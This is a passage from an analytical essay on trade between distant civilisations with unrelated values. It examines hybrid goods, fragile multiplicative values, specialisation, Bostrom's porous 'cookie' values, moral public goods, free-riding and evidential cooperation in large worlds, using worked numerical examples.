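Now suppose the scores have a fat tail, so that designs become four times rarer each time the score doubles. The best designs then score far above the rest, and for each civilisation only about three of the trillion reach 60% of the best score. The chance that even one design does so for both is about one in 130 billion, so the two civilisations would do better to divide the region.

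Moorhouse and MacAskill's conclusion therefore follows from their premise about fat tails, provided the two sets of scores are unrelated. If some designs tend to do well on both, hybrid goods may be common even when the tails are fat. Other writers disagree about how often this happens.

*Universes can specialize*, an online essay about trade between universes with different physical laws, distinguishes compromises between flexible preferences from compromises between rigid ones. Many different designs would satisfy someone who dislikes suffering and wants all sentient beings to have fairly happy and meaningful lives, but doesn't need the lives to be extremely happy or the beings to be numerous. The essay expresses doubt that much compromise is possible between people who want to maximise paperclips, staples and happiness respectively, but describes this as an intuition and notes that others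 have the opposite one. It also treats hybrid goods as less important than the gains from letting each universe make what it is best at making.

Emery Cooper, one of the experts the author consulted, disagrees. In an off-the-cuff reply quoted in the essay, Cooper expects compromise goods to matter a great deal, partly because many values concern groups of complex minds. Such values are partially compatible and require some of the same resources. Someone who wants wise minds and someone who wants blissful ones both have to create minds with memories, senses, a supply of energy and companions.

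The gain depends on how much of the resources serves both sides. Suppose a blissful mind and a wise mind need the same amount of resources, and a fraction s of that amount goes to things any complex mind needs. The rest produces the bliss in one case and the wisdom in the other. A mind with both needs 2 − s times the resources of a mind with only one, so a region full of such minds gives each side 1/(2 − s) of its maximum.

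| Share of the cost that both kinds of mind need | Value of one region to each side | Total for each from two regions |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 50% | 1.00 |
| 10% | 53% | 1.05 |
| 50% | 67% | 1.33 |
| 90% | 91% | 1.82 |

If the shared cost is zero, the blissful and wise society is no better than two separate societies. If it is 90%, the society comes close to the maximum, which is twice the value of two separate societies. A shared cost of about 59% gives a total of 1.41, the same as a quarter-circle frontier.

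This calculation assumes that bliss requires a complex mind. Suppose that half of the resources a mind needs serve both values, but the people who want bliss then discover a simple device that produces as much bliss as a blissful mind with a tenth of the resources. Their maximum rises tenfold. The blissful and wise society still gives the people who want wisdom 67% of their maximum, but it now gives the people who want bliss less than 7% of theirs. The shares add up to 73%, so dividing the region would be better. The device is an example of the highly particular best use that Forethought has in mind.

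Cooper and the essay could therefore both be right, about different values. Paperclips and staples have nothing in common except steel. Friendship, wisdom and bliss might require mostly the same resources, but only until someone finds a way to produce one of them alone with fewer. Hybrid goods would then become less promising as technology improved, because such shortcuts would be easier to find. A shortcut is less likely for friendship or justice than for a mere feeling, because friendship and justice require several interacting minds.

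Cooper also expects some value systems to include a concern for diversity within a universe, which may be fairly easy to satisfy. A civilisation that fills its region with copies of one ideal arrangement could use slightly different settings in different places. Small departures from the ideal lose very little value, so it could produce a good deal of variety without noticeable loss. This would satisfy people who want the copies to differ at all, but do little for those who want them to differ greatly.

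### Which values combine easily

The form of a value system affects how easily others can serve it, whatever it favours. Two civilisations might each be able to share a design with a third but not with each other. A staple maker can make its staples red for one partner or blue for another, but no staple can be entirely red and entirely blue. Colour is not the only feature the maker can vary, however. If one partner cares about colour, another about a pattern on the surface and a third about the direction the staple points, all four civilisations could share one design. Large groups can share a hybrid good more easily when each member cares about something that the rest ignore.

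A civilisation that wants as many happy people as possible gains whenever another civilisation creates some, but one that cares only about the average happiness of everyone who exists might lose. If its own ten billion people have an average happiness of 90 on some scale and a partner creates ten billion more at 80, the average falls to 85. It would want the new people only if they were happier, on average, than its own. Usually it would do better to ask its partners to make the people they were already going to create slightly happier.

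Some civilisations may value only the first copy of each thing. If a civilisation wants every possible symphony to exist but has no use for a second copy, two partners who independently compose the same symphony for it have wasted half their effort. Other values depend on connections. A civilisation that wants the largest possible choir in which every singer can hear all the others gains nothing from a singer in another galaxy. It could still trade with its neighbours, but more distant civilisations beyond its reach could offer it very little.

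People who mainly want to prevent something make good trading partners, provided that nobody else is determined to produce it. Others may be able to help them just by leaving that thing out of a design, which can still serve almost any other purpose. For example, the robotics company could leave pain out of its training algorithm. But if another civilisation wants the thing they want to prevent, their values are opposed and no design can satisfy both. Each could then offer only to pursue its own goal less.

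### When losing one feature loses everything

All these calculations add up the value of separate features, so a gain on one can make up for a loss on another. But Moorhouse and MacAskill suggest that the value of a future may be closer to a product of several fairly independent factors, such as happiness, autonomy and diversity. A future of happy, free clones could then fall far short of the ideal because it lacks diversity, and so could a future with a wide variety of happy drones, because they lack autonomy.

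The difference is large even with only a few features. Suppose a design has ten features, each scored from 0 to 1. If value is the sum of these scores, each feature contributes at most a tenth of the maximum total.

| Change to the design | Value if the features add up | Value if the features multiply |
|---|---|---|
| One feature falls to 0.9 | 0.99 | 0.90 |
| One feature falls to 0 | 0.90 | 0 |
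| All ten fall to 0.9 | 0.90 | 0.35 |
| All ten fall to 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.03 |

If the total is the product of ten feature scores, lowering one score from 1 to 0.9 reduces the total by 10%, but lowering it to zero makes the total zero, however high the other nine are.

Moorhouse and MacAskill use a similar model to show how rare very good futures might be. In their model, value is the product of several factors, each equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1. With five factors, the average factor scores 0.5, but the average future is worth only about 0.03. A future at the 75th percentile is worth 0.034, and one at the 99.9th percentile is worth about 0.48. To support multiplying the factors, they consider a person whose life is going well in every way except for chronic pain or severe depression, and suggest that this person's wellbeing may be much closer to that of an ordinary life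 than to that of the best lives. The example is persuasive, but it does not establish a strict product, in which a factor of zero would make the whole life worthless. Many people in chronic pain would say that their lives are still worth a great deal.

Yudkowsky defends a stronger claim in *Value is Fragile*, the essay that contains his example of a mind without boredom. Another example is a mind that has the feelings humans most enjoy but doesn't care whether they are about anything real. It feels as if it has made an important discovery or helped a friend, although it has done neither. He also describes the reverse, an agent that makes real discoveries but has no experiences, so nobody enjoys them. He is not sure that such an agent is possible. He thinks that in each case the one missing element would remove nearly all the worth of the future. *Complexity of value*, an entry on the AI Alignment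 Forum, compares this with dialling nine of the ten digits of a friend's phone number correctly, which does not connect the caller to someone 90% similar to the friend.

Yudkowsky does not believe that every feature is like this. He writes only that more than one possible "single blow" would be enough. He refers to his earlier posts for most of the supporting argument. *In Praise of Boredom* puts sympathy, boredom and consciousness at the top of a list of human qualities whose loss would remove most of the expected value of the future. These three are candidates for the core of human values, the features that people would not give up in a bargain.

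Another civilisation might easily fail to see that boredom belongs on such a list. Yudkowsky argues that most possible minds that maximise something would explore only as much as was useful, then keep repeating the best option they had found. To a mind like that, the human wish for novelty for its own sake would look like an accident of evolution. It might regard giving up boredom as a trivial concession, especially if it was willing to respect thousands of other human preferences. Only humans could correct it, because whether a feature is free or part of the core can be judged only by the values of the civilisation that would have to change it.

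### What fragile values do to trade

Very small concessions may still be worthwhile when values are fragile. Suppose a maker changes the settings of all ten features slightly, so that the value of each falls from 1 to 0.995, as the value of the habitats did when the builders changed the area of water by 0.1. The product falls to about 0.95. This is a bigger loss than changing a single feature would cause, but the partner may receive ten separate benefits in return. Each loss is still second-order, so halving the changes would cut the total loss to about a quarter.

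Halfway designs do much worse. A halfway design on a quarter-circle frontier scores 71% on each feature. If a civilisation cares about ten features and their scores multiply, the whole design is worth about 3% to it. Two civilisations with values like these could each give part of their region to the other's favourite design and make only slight changes to their own, but they should not look for a design midway between the two.

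Fragility also affects what the other side receives. The argument for small concessions assumes that small changes to the maker's preferred design would make it better for the receiver. If the receiver's values are a product and the design scores zero on two of the factors, improving only one of them gives the receiver nothing. Raising both to 0.1 gives it at most 0.01. People who want conscious beings with varied lives and friendships get almost nothing from a universe of staples, even if the staples are arranged in beautiful patterns. To give such people anything of value, the staple makers would have to set aside some steel and build a small but complete world.

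The result is very different when a partner's design lacks only one factor. Yudkowsky's civilisation without boredom has nearly everything humans care about except variety. Suppose it could vary the experience widely while losing 5% of the value by its own standards, and that this would raise the missing factor to 0.8. If every other factor were already at 1, the value of the civilisation's region to humans would rise from zero to 80% of its maximum. The two shares would be 0.95 and 0.8, which add up to 1.75.

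Two civilisations with nearly parallel values have little to gain from trade if those values are sums. If the values are products, a design that nearly matches them can still be worth nothing because one factor is missing, and a bargain that adds the factor can make it worth a great deal. It may therefore matter more to know which factor a partner's design is missing than the angle between the two sets of values. The gain would be smaller if, as Oesterheld thinks, Yudkowsky overstates the harm of repetition. If humans already valued the repeated experience at 50% of the maximum, the variety would give them only another 30%.

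### Three species and their small requests

The story *Three Worlds Collide* (Yudkowsky, 2009) describes species that ask each other for changes that seem minor only to the species asking. The crew of a human ship meets two kinds of aliens. The Babyeaters eat their own children, who are old enough to think and suffer, and consider this the essence of morality. The Superhappies live for pleasure, feel what others feel and are much more powerful than humans.

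The Superhappies propose a compromise that combines the utility functions of all three species, "providing compensation for all changes demanded", in a passage quoted by *Three Worlds Collide/Analysis*, a fan page about the story on All The Tropes. The Babyeaters would eat their children before the children became sentient. To keep the custom as close as possible to the original, the Superhappies would give those children an instinct to flee and scream, and the ability to make simple spoken objections.

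By the Superhappies' standards, this is an ingenious hybrid good because it removes the suffering and preserves everything that anyone can see or hear. But the Babyeaters reject it. According to TV Tropes, another fan site, they use the same word for eating babies and for being moral. If the act has worth only because the child is a real child with a mind, the proposal changes the one thing that mattered. It resembles the offer of robot predators to Dennett.

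The request to humans has the same fault. In *The Super Happy People*, an earlier chapter, the Superhappies explain that they had not expected to meet a species that could travel between stars and yet "fail to have repaired themselves". They regard pain as a defect, so removing it looks to them like a favour. Yudkowsky lists sympathy among the most important human qualities, but the Superhappies treat their own as a mechanism they can adjust. If they ever met a species they could not repair, they would alter their empathy so that they felt an urge to relieve its pain instead of sharing it.

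Readers of the chapter *Three Worlds Decide*, in which the humans consider the terms, argued about whether the deal was fair. As they understood it, humans would lose physical pain and embarrassment and become somewhat more like the Babyeaters, while the Superhappies would learn to make art and jokes. One reader called this preposterously one-sided, arguing that people care more about remaining who they are than about their total utility, and that alien jokes are worth almost nothing to them. Another would accept losing pain if this did not damage other parts of human development. Even readers of the same species disagreed about whether pain was part of the core.

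The promised compensation might fail if values are fragile, in the sense that a design's value is the product of several factors. If a civilisation's values are also linear in resources, twice the resources will make up for one factor falling from 1 to 0.5, and ten times the resources will make up for a fall to 0.1. If the factor falls to zero, no amount is enough. The Superhappies reason as if enough resources could make up for any loss, which is true when values are sums, but true of products only as long as no factor reaches zero.

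One reader proposed a better hybrid, in which the Superhappies would give humans the ability to switch pain on but leave it off by default. Children would not have to suffer before they were able to decide, and adults who considered pain an important part of being human could keep it. The design works for people who value having the choice, but not for anyone who thinks that pain matters because nobody can switch it off.

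Another reader wondered what would happen to the Superhappies if they met one species after another, and each changed the Superhappies' values in the same direction. A feature that loses a tenth of its strength at each of ten meetings ends up at about 35% of its original strength. Any civilisation that makes concessions to many partners in turn faces the same danger, which it can avoid by measuring the total change from its original design instead of the change since the last bargain.

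Unlike ordinary trading partners, the Superhappies in the story are strong enough to impose their terms, and they want to change what the other species value. A design concession changes only what a civilisation makes, and civilisations that never meet could not impose changes on each other even if they wanted to. Each would decide which of its own features it could change without loss, which only it is able to judge. It would still have to work out what the other civilisation would count as a benefit, and that is where the Superhappies went wrong. If they built worlds to please distant humans, they might well leave out pain, thinking this an extra kindness.

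## Gains from specialisation, easily satisfied values and shared goods

Civilisations might gain more by changing what they make than by adjusting the designs of things they already wanted to make. Each could make the product its own universe suits best, set aside a small share of its resources for values that are easily satisfied, or join the others in contributing resources to something they all value slightly. Where one of these arrangements is available, adjusting designs may add little.

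### Universes suited to different products

Oesterheld's paperclip queen and staple king have nothing to trade because steel makes either product equally well in both of their universes. Suppose instead that the two universes have different physical laws, and that each ruler could use all available resources to make one of these amounts:

| | Paperclips only | Staples only |
|---|---|---|
| Queen's universe | 20 million | 100 million |
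| King's universe | 100 million | 20 million |

If both rulers make what they want, the queen has 20 million paperclips and the king has 20 million staples. If each makes what the other wants, each has 100 million, five times as many. The paperclips stay in the king's universe, but the queen values them wherever they are. Each universe's frontier is still a straight line, but their combined frontier bulges outwards, because together they can make 120 million paperclips, 120 million staples, or 100 million of each.

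The gain is larger than the twofold maximum that equal parties can get from design concessions, because the queen values the king's universe five times as much as her own.

Both rulers can gain even if one universe is better for making everything. Suppose the queen could make 400 million paperclips or 800 million staples, and the king only 100 million paperclips or 50 million staples. To make a paperclip, the queen gives up two staples and the king gives up half a staple, so the king has a comparative advantage in paperclips. A complete swap would leave the queen with 100 million paperclips instead of 400 million. But if the king makes only paperclips and the queen uses 15% of her resources for staples, she has 340 + 100 = 440 million paperclips and he has 120 million staples, up from 50 million. Both gain as long as she uses between 6.25% and 25%. They would have nothing to exchange only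 if making a paperclip meant giving up the same number of staples in both universes.

*Universes can specialize* extends this reasoning to every universe whose inhabitants would cooperate. Each should make whatever it has the greatest comparative advantage in making. If such trade works, the galaxies that humans could reach will end up mostly full of one product, which the essay calls "diamonds" as a placeholder. Humans could benefit even if they don't want diamonds and those who do live somewhere unsuited to making what humans want. Making diamonds would earn humans credit with those who value them, and humans could use that credit wherever in the multiverse it would get them the most.

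Nobody knows what would play the role of the diamonds. One reader of the essay thought the most likely candidate was the density of independently evolved intelligent species, which could differ greatly between universes. Another objected that division of labour depends on moving goods to the people who want them. The author replied that the argument requires people to care about goods in other universes, and that many do. This kind of trade therefore excludes civilisations that care only about their own surroundings.

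Anthony DiGiovanni, one of the experts the author consulted, had the impression that people who work on trade between universes already accept specialisation as a baseline policy. Cooper, who expects hybrid goods to matter a great deal, also finds it plausible that universes with different physical laws should specialise. Neither estimates the size of the advantages. They may be smaller than the differences in physics suggest, because a civilisation's surroundings shape both what it can make and what it wants. For example, a species that evolved in oceans will probably value open water and have plenty of it. Similarly, if the queen wants paperclips because her universe is unusually good for making them, specialising would not change what she makes.

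Hybrid designs add little to the gains from specialisation where the advantages are large. Suppose each universe can also make things partway between a paperclip and a staple, on a quarter-circle frontier stretched to fit what that universe does best. If a region is worth 1 to its owner and r to the other party, specialisation alone gives each side r, and the best use of hybrid designs gives each side √(1 + r²).

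| Value of the partner's region compared with one's own (r) | Total from specialisation alone | Total with hybrid designs as well | Added by hybrid designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.41 | 41% |
| 2 | 2.00 | 2.24 | 12% |
| 5 | 5.00 | 5.10 | 2% |

Even a hybrid that fully satisfied both rulers at once would add only 20% when r is 5. This supports the essay's claim that specialisation matters more than hybrid goods, but only for universes that differ greatly. r may be close to 1 for two civilisations in the same universe, with similar materials and the same physics.

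### A market or a joint plan

The essay itself questions the comparison with a market. It suggests that the participants might instead adopt one compromise utility function, a weighted sum of everyone's values, and each do whatever raised the sum most. Gains from specialisation don't require buyers and sellers. *Framing Practicum*, an online essay on comparative advantage, describes a fruit company with two orchards. Growing an extra unit of apples means growing half a unit less of bananas at the first site and a whole unit less at the second. By growing one more unit of apples at the first site and one fewer at the second, the company gains half a unit of bananas and loses no apples.

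Unlike the orchards, the queen and the king have interests of their own. If they adopt a joint function that counts a paperclip and a staple equally, the queen's universe in the unequal example makes only staples and the king's makes only paperclips, so she has a quarter of the paperclips she had before. If the function counts a paperclip as more than two staples, both universes make only paperclips and the king gets nothing. The function must count a paperclip as exactly two staples to allow the queen to divide her resources in the way that benefits them both.

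Under a joint function, then, the weights largely determine who gains. The essay notes that comparative advantage may no longer matter, especially if values are roughly linear. It describes participants choosing terms they would have favoured from behind a veil of ignorance, before knowing which universe they would live in. They might agree, for example, to shift some power away from values that are common in the most productive universes. The queen already knows that her universe is the productive one, so she would have to honour a bargain that she would have accepted only without that knowledge.

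### Values that need very little

Some values take so few resources to satisfy that others lose little by satisfying them completely. In Forethought's essay on convergence, Moorhouse and MacAskill imagine a society in which most people hold common-sense ethical views and a smaller group are total utilitarians, who want as much wellbeing as possible. The majority turns the Milky Way into a common-sense utopia, and the utilitarians take all the other reachable galaxies. Each group gets a future very close to the best possible by its own standards.

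The majority gets nearly everything it wants from one galaxy, so it can leave the rest to the utilitarians. With a hundred billion galaxies, the utilitarians lose almost nothing by giving up one. If they started with 1% of the galaxies, they would end up with almost a hundred times as much. This division doesn't require a hybrid good, but it fails if the majority also wants more galaxies or cannot tolerate what the utilitarians do with theirs.

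Moorhouse and MacAskill list other differences that could lead to trade even in a technologically advanced society. Some groups might want rocky planets to live on, while others might want to preserve the most beautiful parts of the cosmos. Groups could also differ in how much they prefer nearby resources, how soon they want them, and how willing they are to accept a galaxy that aliens may already have settled.

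This opportunity can disappear as people become richer. If a bargain took place now, people whose strongest wishes are for food, shelter and comfort could get most of what they want with few resources. Once they are very rich, they will already have those things, and their remaining wants may grow in proportion to their resources. Moorhouse and MacAskill conclude that the same bargaining procedure could have very different results depending on when it took place.

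The division of galaxies also concerns groups that could otherwise have claimed the same territory, whereas civilisations that never meet have no such claims to settle. A civilisation that wants only one pleasant galaxy can build it at home, and then needs nothing from a trading partner even though it could give away a great deal.

A civilisation that wanted a little in every region would have something to ask of civilisations elsewhere. Bostrom (2014), in *Hail Mary, Value Porosity, and Utility Diversification*, calls such a value "porous". It concerns a large volume of space, but doing everything that can be done for it in any one place takes few resources. His example is an agent that wants at least one "cookie" in each Hubble volume, a region about the size of the observable universe. The cookie is a small object, such as a particular one-megabyte data file. The agent can make the cookie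 in its own region but depends on others for the rest.

Suppose one civilisation wants only cookies, a hundred others have linear values, and each controls one region. The first makes its own cookie, then devotes the rest of its region to the values of the other hundred in equal shares. Each of the hundred gains about 1% and in return makes a cookie for the first, using almost none of its own resources. The first civilisation now has 101 cookies instead of one. Each cookie it receives is in effect a design concession, and it matters so much to the first civilisation because no amount of effort in its own region could replace it.

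### Bostrom's cookie and its problems

Bostrom proposes deliberately giving an artificial agent a porous value, in case people build a superintelligent AI and fail to give it the values they intended. If that AI also wanted cookies, AIs elsewhere could gain some influence over it by making them, and a few of those AIs might care about humans. The simplest version of his formula for the agent's utility is U = U₁(1 + γU₂). U₁ is the agent's utility from its main goal, such as making paperclips. U₂ is the fraction of independently originating AIs elsewhere that make a cookie, and γ sets how much the cookies matter.

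Bostrom writes that a paperclip maximiser with γ at 0.1 and a hundred billion galaxies under its control would give up as many as a billion of them to persuade another 1% of these AIs to make a cookie. His formula gives a hundred million, because raising U₂ from 0 to 0.01 raises U by 0.1 × 0.01, or 0.1%. He then supposes that the other AIs capture 1% of the surplus, that 1% of them have any human-friendly values, and that these values carry 1% of the weight in that group's decisions. Humans would still receive a thousand galaxies on his figure, or a hundred on the corrected one, which is more than enough for anyone who would be content with the Milky Way.

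The arrangement could waste most of this surplus. A cookie-lover has a limited amount of influence to give away, so each civilisation receives less as more of them make cookies for it. Eventually a share is worth no more than the resources needed to make a cookie, and making cookies has used up the whole gain. To avoid this, Bostrom proposes making the cookie-lover care only about cookies from a limited catchment area, such as the nearest N AIs.

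If there are many cookie-lovers, each could also find trade unnecessary. An agent can enjoy the kind of cookie it wants without giving anything up if others are already trading for it. Bostrom suggests that the agent should value only cookies made specifically to trade with it, though he acknowledges that this would require a way to define what would have happened if the agent had wanted something else.

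Makers might also compete wastefully. If the agent values the fraction of all AIs that make a cookie, any AI can gain influence by copying itself. Together, the AIs might use as many resources competing as they could gain. Counting only AIs that originated independently removes this incentive, but each AI still has a reason to prevent others from arising.

The makers must also be able to guess what to make. Bostrom considers using the human genome as the cookie, so that only AIs descended from human-like species would know the recipe, but no other species would have the same DNA in a small universe. A universe large enough to contain such species would also contain many others that had set their own genomes as cookies. A maker could then build almost any plausible genome and expect it to satisfy some agent, so the recipe would not select partners that resemble humans.

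It is uncertain how many civilisations would have porous values without anyone planning it. In the reply quoted in *Universes can specialize*, Cooper expects "porous and situational values" to account for a significant part of the value at stake, though not of the resources. Their holders could probably satisfy them at low prices. In the essay's example, Alice would pay a great deal for a particular QR code to exist in another universe. A civilisation there cannot charge her much, because its neighbours could also make the code and competition would push the price down to cost. Alice would keep nearly all of the gain, so the civilisations that made the code would have little reason to count such trades among their main opportunities.

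### Goods that everyone values a little

Many agents may value the same thing for moral reasons, wherever it exists and whoever pays for it. Paul Christiano calls such a thing a moral public good. Poverty relief is one example. The economist Milton Friedman observed in 1962 that people might all be willing to contribute to it provided everyone else did, and Forethought credits him with first identifying this problem.

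In a thought experiment from Forethought's essay on the subject, a million people each own a distant galaxy. They can fill it with simulated copies of themselves or with something everyone values, such as civilisations of happy people, which the essay calls "consensium". Everyone has linear values, values copies of themselves a thousand times as much as consensium, and cares nothing for copies of anyone else. If a galaxy of consensium is worth 1 to each person, the possible results are as follows.

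| What people do with their galaxies | Value to the person concerned |
|---|---|
| Everyone makes copies | 1,000 |
| This person alone makes consensium | 1 |
| Everyone makes consensium | 1,000,000 |
| Everyone except this person makes consensium | 1,000,999 |

If they all switch, each loses 1,000 and gains 1,000,000, a thousandfold increase. In general, the multiplier is the number of people divided by how many times more they value the private good than the shared one. If there were only a thousand of them, they would break even.

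A million parties with orthogonal values would also gain a thousandfold on a spherical frontier, but their common design would have to serve a million unrelated value systems. Consensium needs only one feature that all the parties value.

The shared value can be extremely small. If we write these people's values as vectors, the inner product of any two is about one millionth. This source of gain disappears if values are wholly orthogonal, because nobody would value anything that others wanted. Small accidental overlaps between pairs of civilisations would not be enough either, because a large group has to value the same thing. At the other extreme, people with identical values would fund the shared good without a bargain.

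In Forethought's more detailed example, the gains depend sharply on how many people take part and how much they value each good. Ten billion people have $10,000 each. They can spend it on basic goods, which have quickly diminishing returns, on copies of themselves, or on consensium, which they value a five-billionth as much as copies. Without coordination, each person spends $400 on basics and $9,600 on copies. With coordination, everyone contributes together, so each dollar a person gives to consensium means ten billion dollars are spent on it. Each person then spends $100 on basics and $9,900 on consensium. By the essay's utility function, each person's total rises from 260 to 505. It less than doubles because there are only twice as many people as the minimum of five billion, below which they would spend nothing on consensium. Forethought considers it quite plausible that people would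 value copies a few thousand or a few million times as much as consensium, and somewhat plausible that the ratio would be a few billion.

Agents may also prefer to cooperate with a smaller group whose values are closer to their own. Forethought describes a nationalist who values his nation's benefit at 0.01 per unit of resources and consensium at 0.0001. He can cooperate with a billion fellow nationalists on the first, or with all ten billion people on the second. Cooperating with the nationalists is worth 1 billion × 0.01 = 10 million to him, and cooperating with everyone is worth 10 billion × 0.0001 = 1 million, so he joins the nationalists. Civilisations might likewise form coalitions around fairly specific goods instead of those that the most civilisations could support.

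It is unclear what a very large coalition would fund. Even two benevolent civilisations may disagree about which minds matter, so one might see little value in what the other considers consensium. Forethought also points out that some possible shared goods would be worthless or bad, such as empty space kept as a nature reserve or the excessive punishment of wrongdoers.

### Free-riding, and preferences that defeat the argument

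In the million-person example, each person does best by continuing to make copies while everyone else makes consensium. They gain 999 and still benefit from the others' consensium. Governments solve this problem with taxes, which Forethought thinks is the best approach within a society, but civilisations that never meet have no common government. Forethought argues that evidential cooperation in large worlds (ECL), which means cooperating because one's choice is evidence that similar agents elsewhere choose likewise, would remove the incentive to free-ride. A civilisation's choice to keep its resources would be evidence that similar civilisations were keeping theirs.

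Voluntary contracts can fail to fund shared goods. Forethought models an assurance contract, under which people pay only if enough others sign. If the contract requires everyone's signature, one mistaken or stubborn person can block it. If it requires only 90%, each person can decline to sign and hope that enough others will. In that case, with a thousand people who value the shared good 1% as much as the private one, each signs with a probability of about 89.5% in equilibrium, and the contract takes effect about a third of the time.

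Larger groups do better if their members value the shared good enough. For a hundred million people who value it at 0.1% of the private good, the contract succeeds with 99% probability. If they value it at 0.001%, the probability falls to 0.001%, although success would give each signatory a benefit worth $900 for a payment of $1. These figures are for a single round of simultaneous decisions. Forethought spent less time on mechanisms with several rounds, in which people could see who had already contributed.

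Advanced agents might also free-ride by altering their own values. An agent that expected an offer to fund consensium could make itself stop caring about it. The organiser would then leave that agent out, and the others would fund what it had originally wanted. If everyone did this, nobody would be left to fund consensium. An organiser could commit in advance to including everyone who had ever cared about consensium, but potential contributors would then have a reason to alter themselves before the organiser made the commitment.

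The argument can also fail if preferences are not linear. Some people may spend a fixed fraction of their resources on shared goods, whatever the price. Forethought thinks this describes much present behaviour, since people who learn that charities are more effective than they thought rarely give a much larger share of their income. If everyone always gives 10%, coordination makes the shared good seem cheaper but doesn't lead anyone to spend more on it.

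In other cases, dividing resources among more people reduces what they spend on the shared good. Suppose each person wants only one unit of resources for private use, but puts getting it ahead of the shared good even when everyone coordinates. A single owner of 10,000 units spends one unit privately and 9,999 on the shared good. A thousand owners of the same total spend 1,000 units privately and only 9,000 on the shared good. With more gradual diminishing returns, such as a square root, Forethought finds that many people together spend more on the shared good than a single owner if they coordinate, but less if they don't.

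Linear values may still be a reasonable approximation for civilisations in a very large universe. Forethought notes that even if the value of consensium levels off as the total grows, one agent can usually change the total only slightly, and almost any smooth curve is nearly straight over a short stretch. This applies to a civilisation acting alone, but a coalition large enough to change the total substantially could reach the part where the curve flattens.

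Civilisations with wholly orthogonal values can still gain from trade in three ways, through specialisation, easily satisfied values and design concessions. Design concessions are probably available to the most pairs of civilisations, since they require neither different physics nor an agent that wants a little of something everywhere. However, they have the smallest maximum gain when only two equal parties take part.

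| Source of gain | What it requires | Ceiling | Main weak point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design concessions and hybrid goods | Designs that lose the maker little and give the other side much | Twofold for two equal parties with linear values, N-fold for N | Highly particular or fragile values leave few good designs |
| Specialisation | Universes with different relative costs, and agents who value goods elsewhere | No fixed limit; fivefold in the first example | Civilisations may already want what their surroundings suit |
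| Dividing resources by need | At least one side that needs only a small share | 1/s for a side that starts with a share s | Rich agents may want more of everything that is left |
| Porous values | An agent that wants something small and cheap in many regions | For its holder, the number of regions; for the others, a share of what the holder gives up | Too many makers, free-riding and contests for influence |
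| Moral public goods | A good that a large group all value at least slightly | Group size divided by how many times more each values private goods | Free-riding, and preferences that do not respond to price |

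## How civilisations that never meet could trade

Specialisation, design concessions and shared goods all require a civilisation to do something for others, and it needs a reason to expect something in return. On Earth, contracts, courts and reputation provide that reason. Civilisations in distant galaxies would have only weak substitutes, and civilisations too far apart for light to travel between them would have none.

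### Bargaining across a supercluster

Tomasik imagines a congress at the centre of the Virgo Supercluster, a collection of galaxies 110 million light-years across that includes the Milky Way. The most distant galaxies would send digital copies of their representatives by radio. The copies would take 55 million years to arrive, and the decisions would take as long to return, so one round of negotiation would last about 110 million years. If dark energy takes a trillion years to carry the galaxies too far apart to communicate, there would be time for at most about 10,000 rounds, since the expansion of space would lengthen the journeys.

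Signal strength is probably a smaller obstacle than delay. Tomasik cites an estimate that a transmission with an effective power of 22 terawatts is detectable at 720 light-years, and the range grows with the square root of the power. A signal sent directly across 55 million light-years would therefore need about 130 billion terawatts, which is only about a three-thousandth of the Sun's output. Relay stations between the stars would reduce the power needed.

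Checking that distant galaxies keep their promises would be harder. The parties could send inspectors, but a cheating galaxy could destroy them, and Tomasik sees no clear way for an honest galaxy to prove at the next congress that it had left them alone. He thinks it might work better if every galaxy contained a similar balance of factions, which could watch each other locally. Factions from one planet could arrange this before they spread, by agreeing to carry the same compromise everywhere. But their descendants would have to keep the same goals for billions of years, and civilisations that began on different planets never shared a starting point where they could make such a deal.

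Repeated dealings can sustain cooperation without a court. Tomasik points to the political scientist Robert Axelrod's tournaments of repeated prisoner's dilemmas. In each round of this game, a player gains by defecting whatever the other does, but both do worse if both defect than if both cooperate. The successful strategies started by cooperating and answered defection with defection. This might be practical within the Milky Way, where a round of negotiation would take about 100,000 years. But across the supercluster, a civilisation could wait tens of millions of years to learn that one in another galaxy had cheated it, and its retaliation would take as long to arrive.

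Even this slow bargaining requires signals. Treutlein thinks it probable that the universe is very large or infinite and contains vast numbers of civilisations in regions that can never affect each other. Any trade between those regions would have to work without contact.

### A choice as evidence about other choices

Evidential cooperation in large worlds, or ECL, is based on a game that the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter described in 1983. In Oesterheld's version, 20 people receive the same letter and must each answer C (cooperate) or D (defect) without consulting the others. A player who answers C gives each of the other 19 players $2, and a player who answers D receives $5. Every player cares only about their own money. The letter says that Hofstadter chose the players because they reason similarly about strange problems like this one.

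| Your answer | If the other 19 all cooperate | If the other 19 all defect |
|---|---|---|
| C | $38 | $0 |
| D | $43 | $5 |

Defecting always pays a player $5 more than cooperating, so players who follow standard game theory defect. But if all 20 players defect, each gets $5, instead of the $38 each would get if all cooperated.

Oesterheld starts with an easier version of the game, in which the other 19 players are exact copies of you in identical circumstances. If their brains work deterministically, all 20 of you will give the same answer. Each of you then gets $38 if you answer C and $5 otherwise, so you should answer C. Suppose instead that one copy has forgotten a childhood memory and another received the letter in a different typeface. These differences hardly affect how anyone reasons about the game, so your answer is still strong evidence of theirs. The evidence weakens as the differences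 accumulate, but it doesn't disappear as long as the players still reason in partly the same way. Hofstadter called cooperation on these grounds superrationality.

In a large group, much weaker evidence is enough. Suppose the probability that each other player cooperates is higher by d if you cooperate. Cooperating then raises your expected income from the other 19 by 38 × d dollars and loses you $5, so you come out ahead if d is above about 13 percentage points. With a thousand other players, 0.25 percentage points is enough, and with a million, 0.00025. This is why ECL needs a large world. Oesterheld supposes that 99.99% of agents have no correlation with us at all, but that a billion others are each 1% more likely to cooperate if we do. If we cooperate, we should then expect 10 million more cooperators.

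Civilisations are in a similar position if they care about what happens elsewhere. Oesterheld describes someone who wants only to reduce suffering and lives where hardly any is left. They could produce one more unit of value by their own standards, or 100 units by the standards of agents elsewhere who want art, science and friendship. In another part of the universe, someone who wants an interesting world already has one, but it still contains a great deal of suffering that would be easy to relieve. If the two reason alike, each can take their own willingness to help as evidence that the other will help too.

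### Helping those who cannot repay

The agents a civilisation helps need not be the ones who help it. Oesterheld shows this with a long line of players, each of whom can give $5 to the next player or keep $2. Nobody knows their place in the line. No player can receive anything from the player they help, even if the game is repeated. But a player who gives has reason to think that the previous player, who faces the same choice, gave too. Giving therefore suggests an income of $5, while keeping the $2 suggests an income of only $2.

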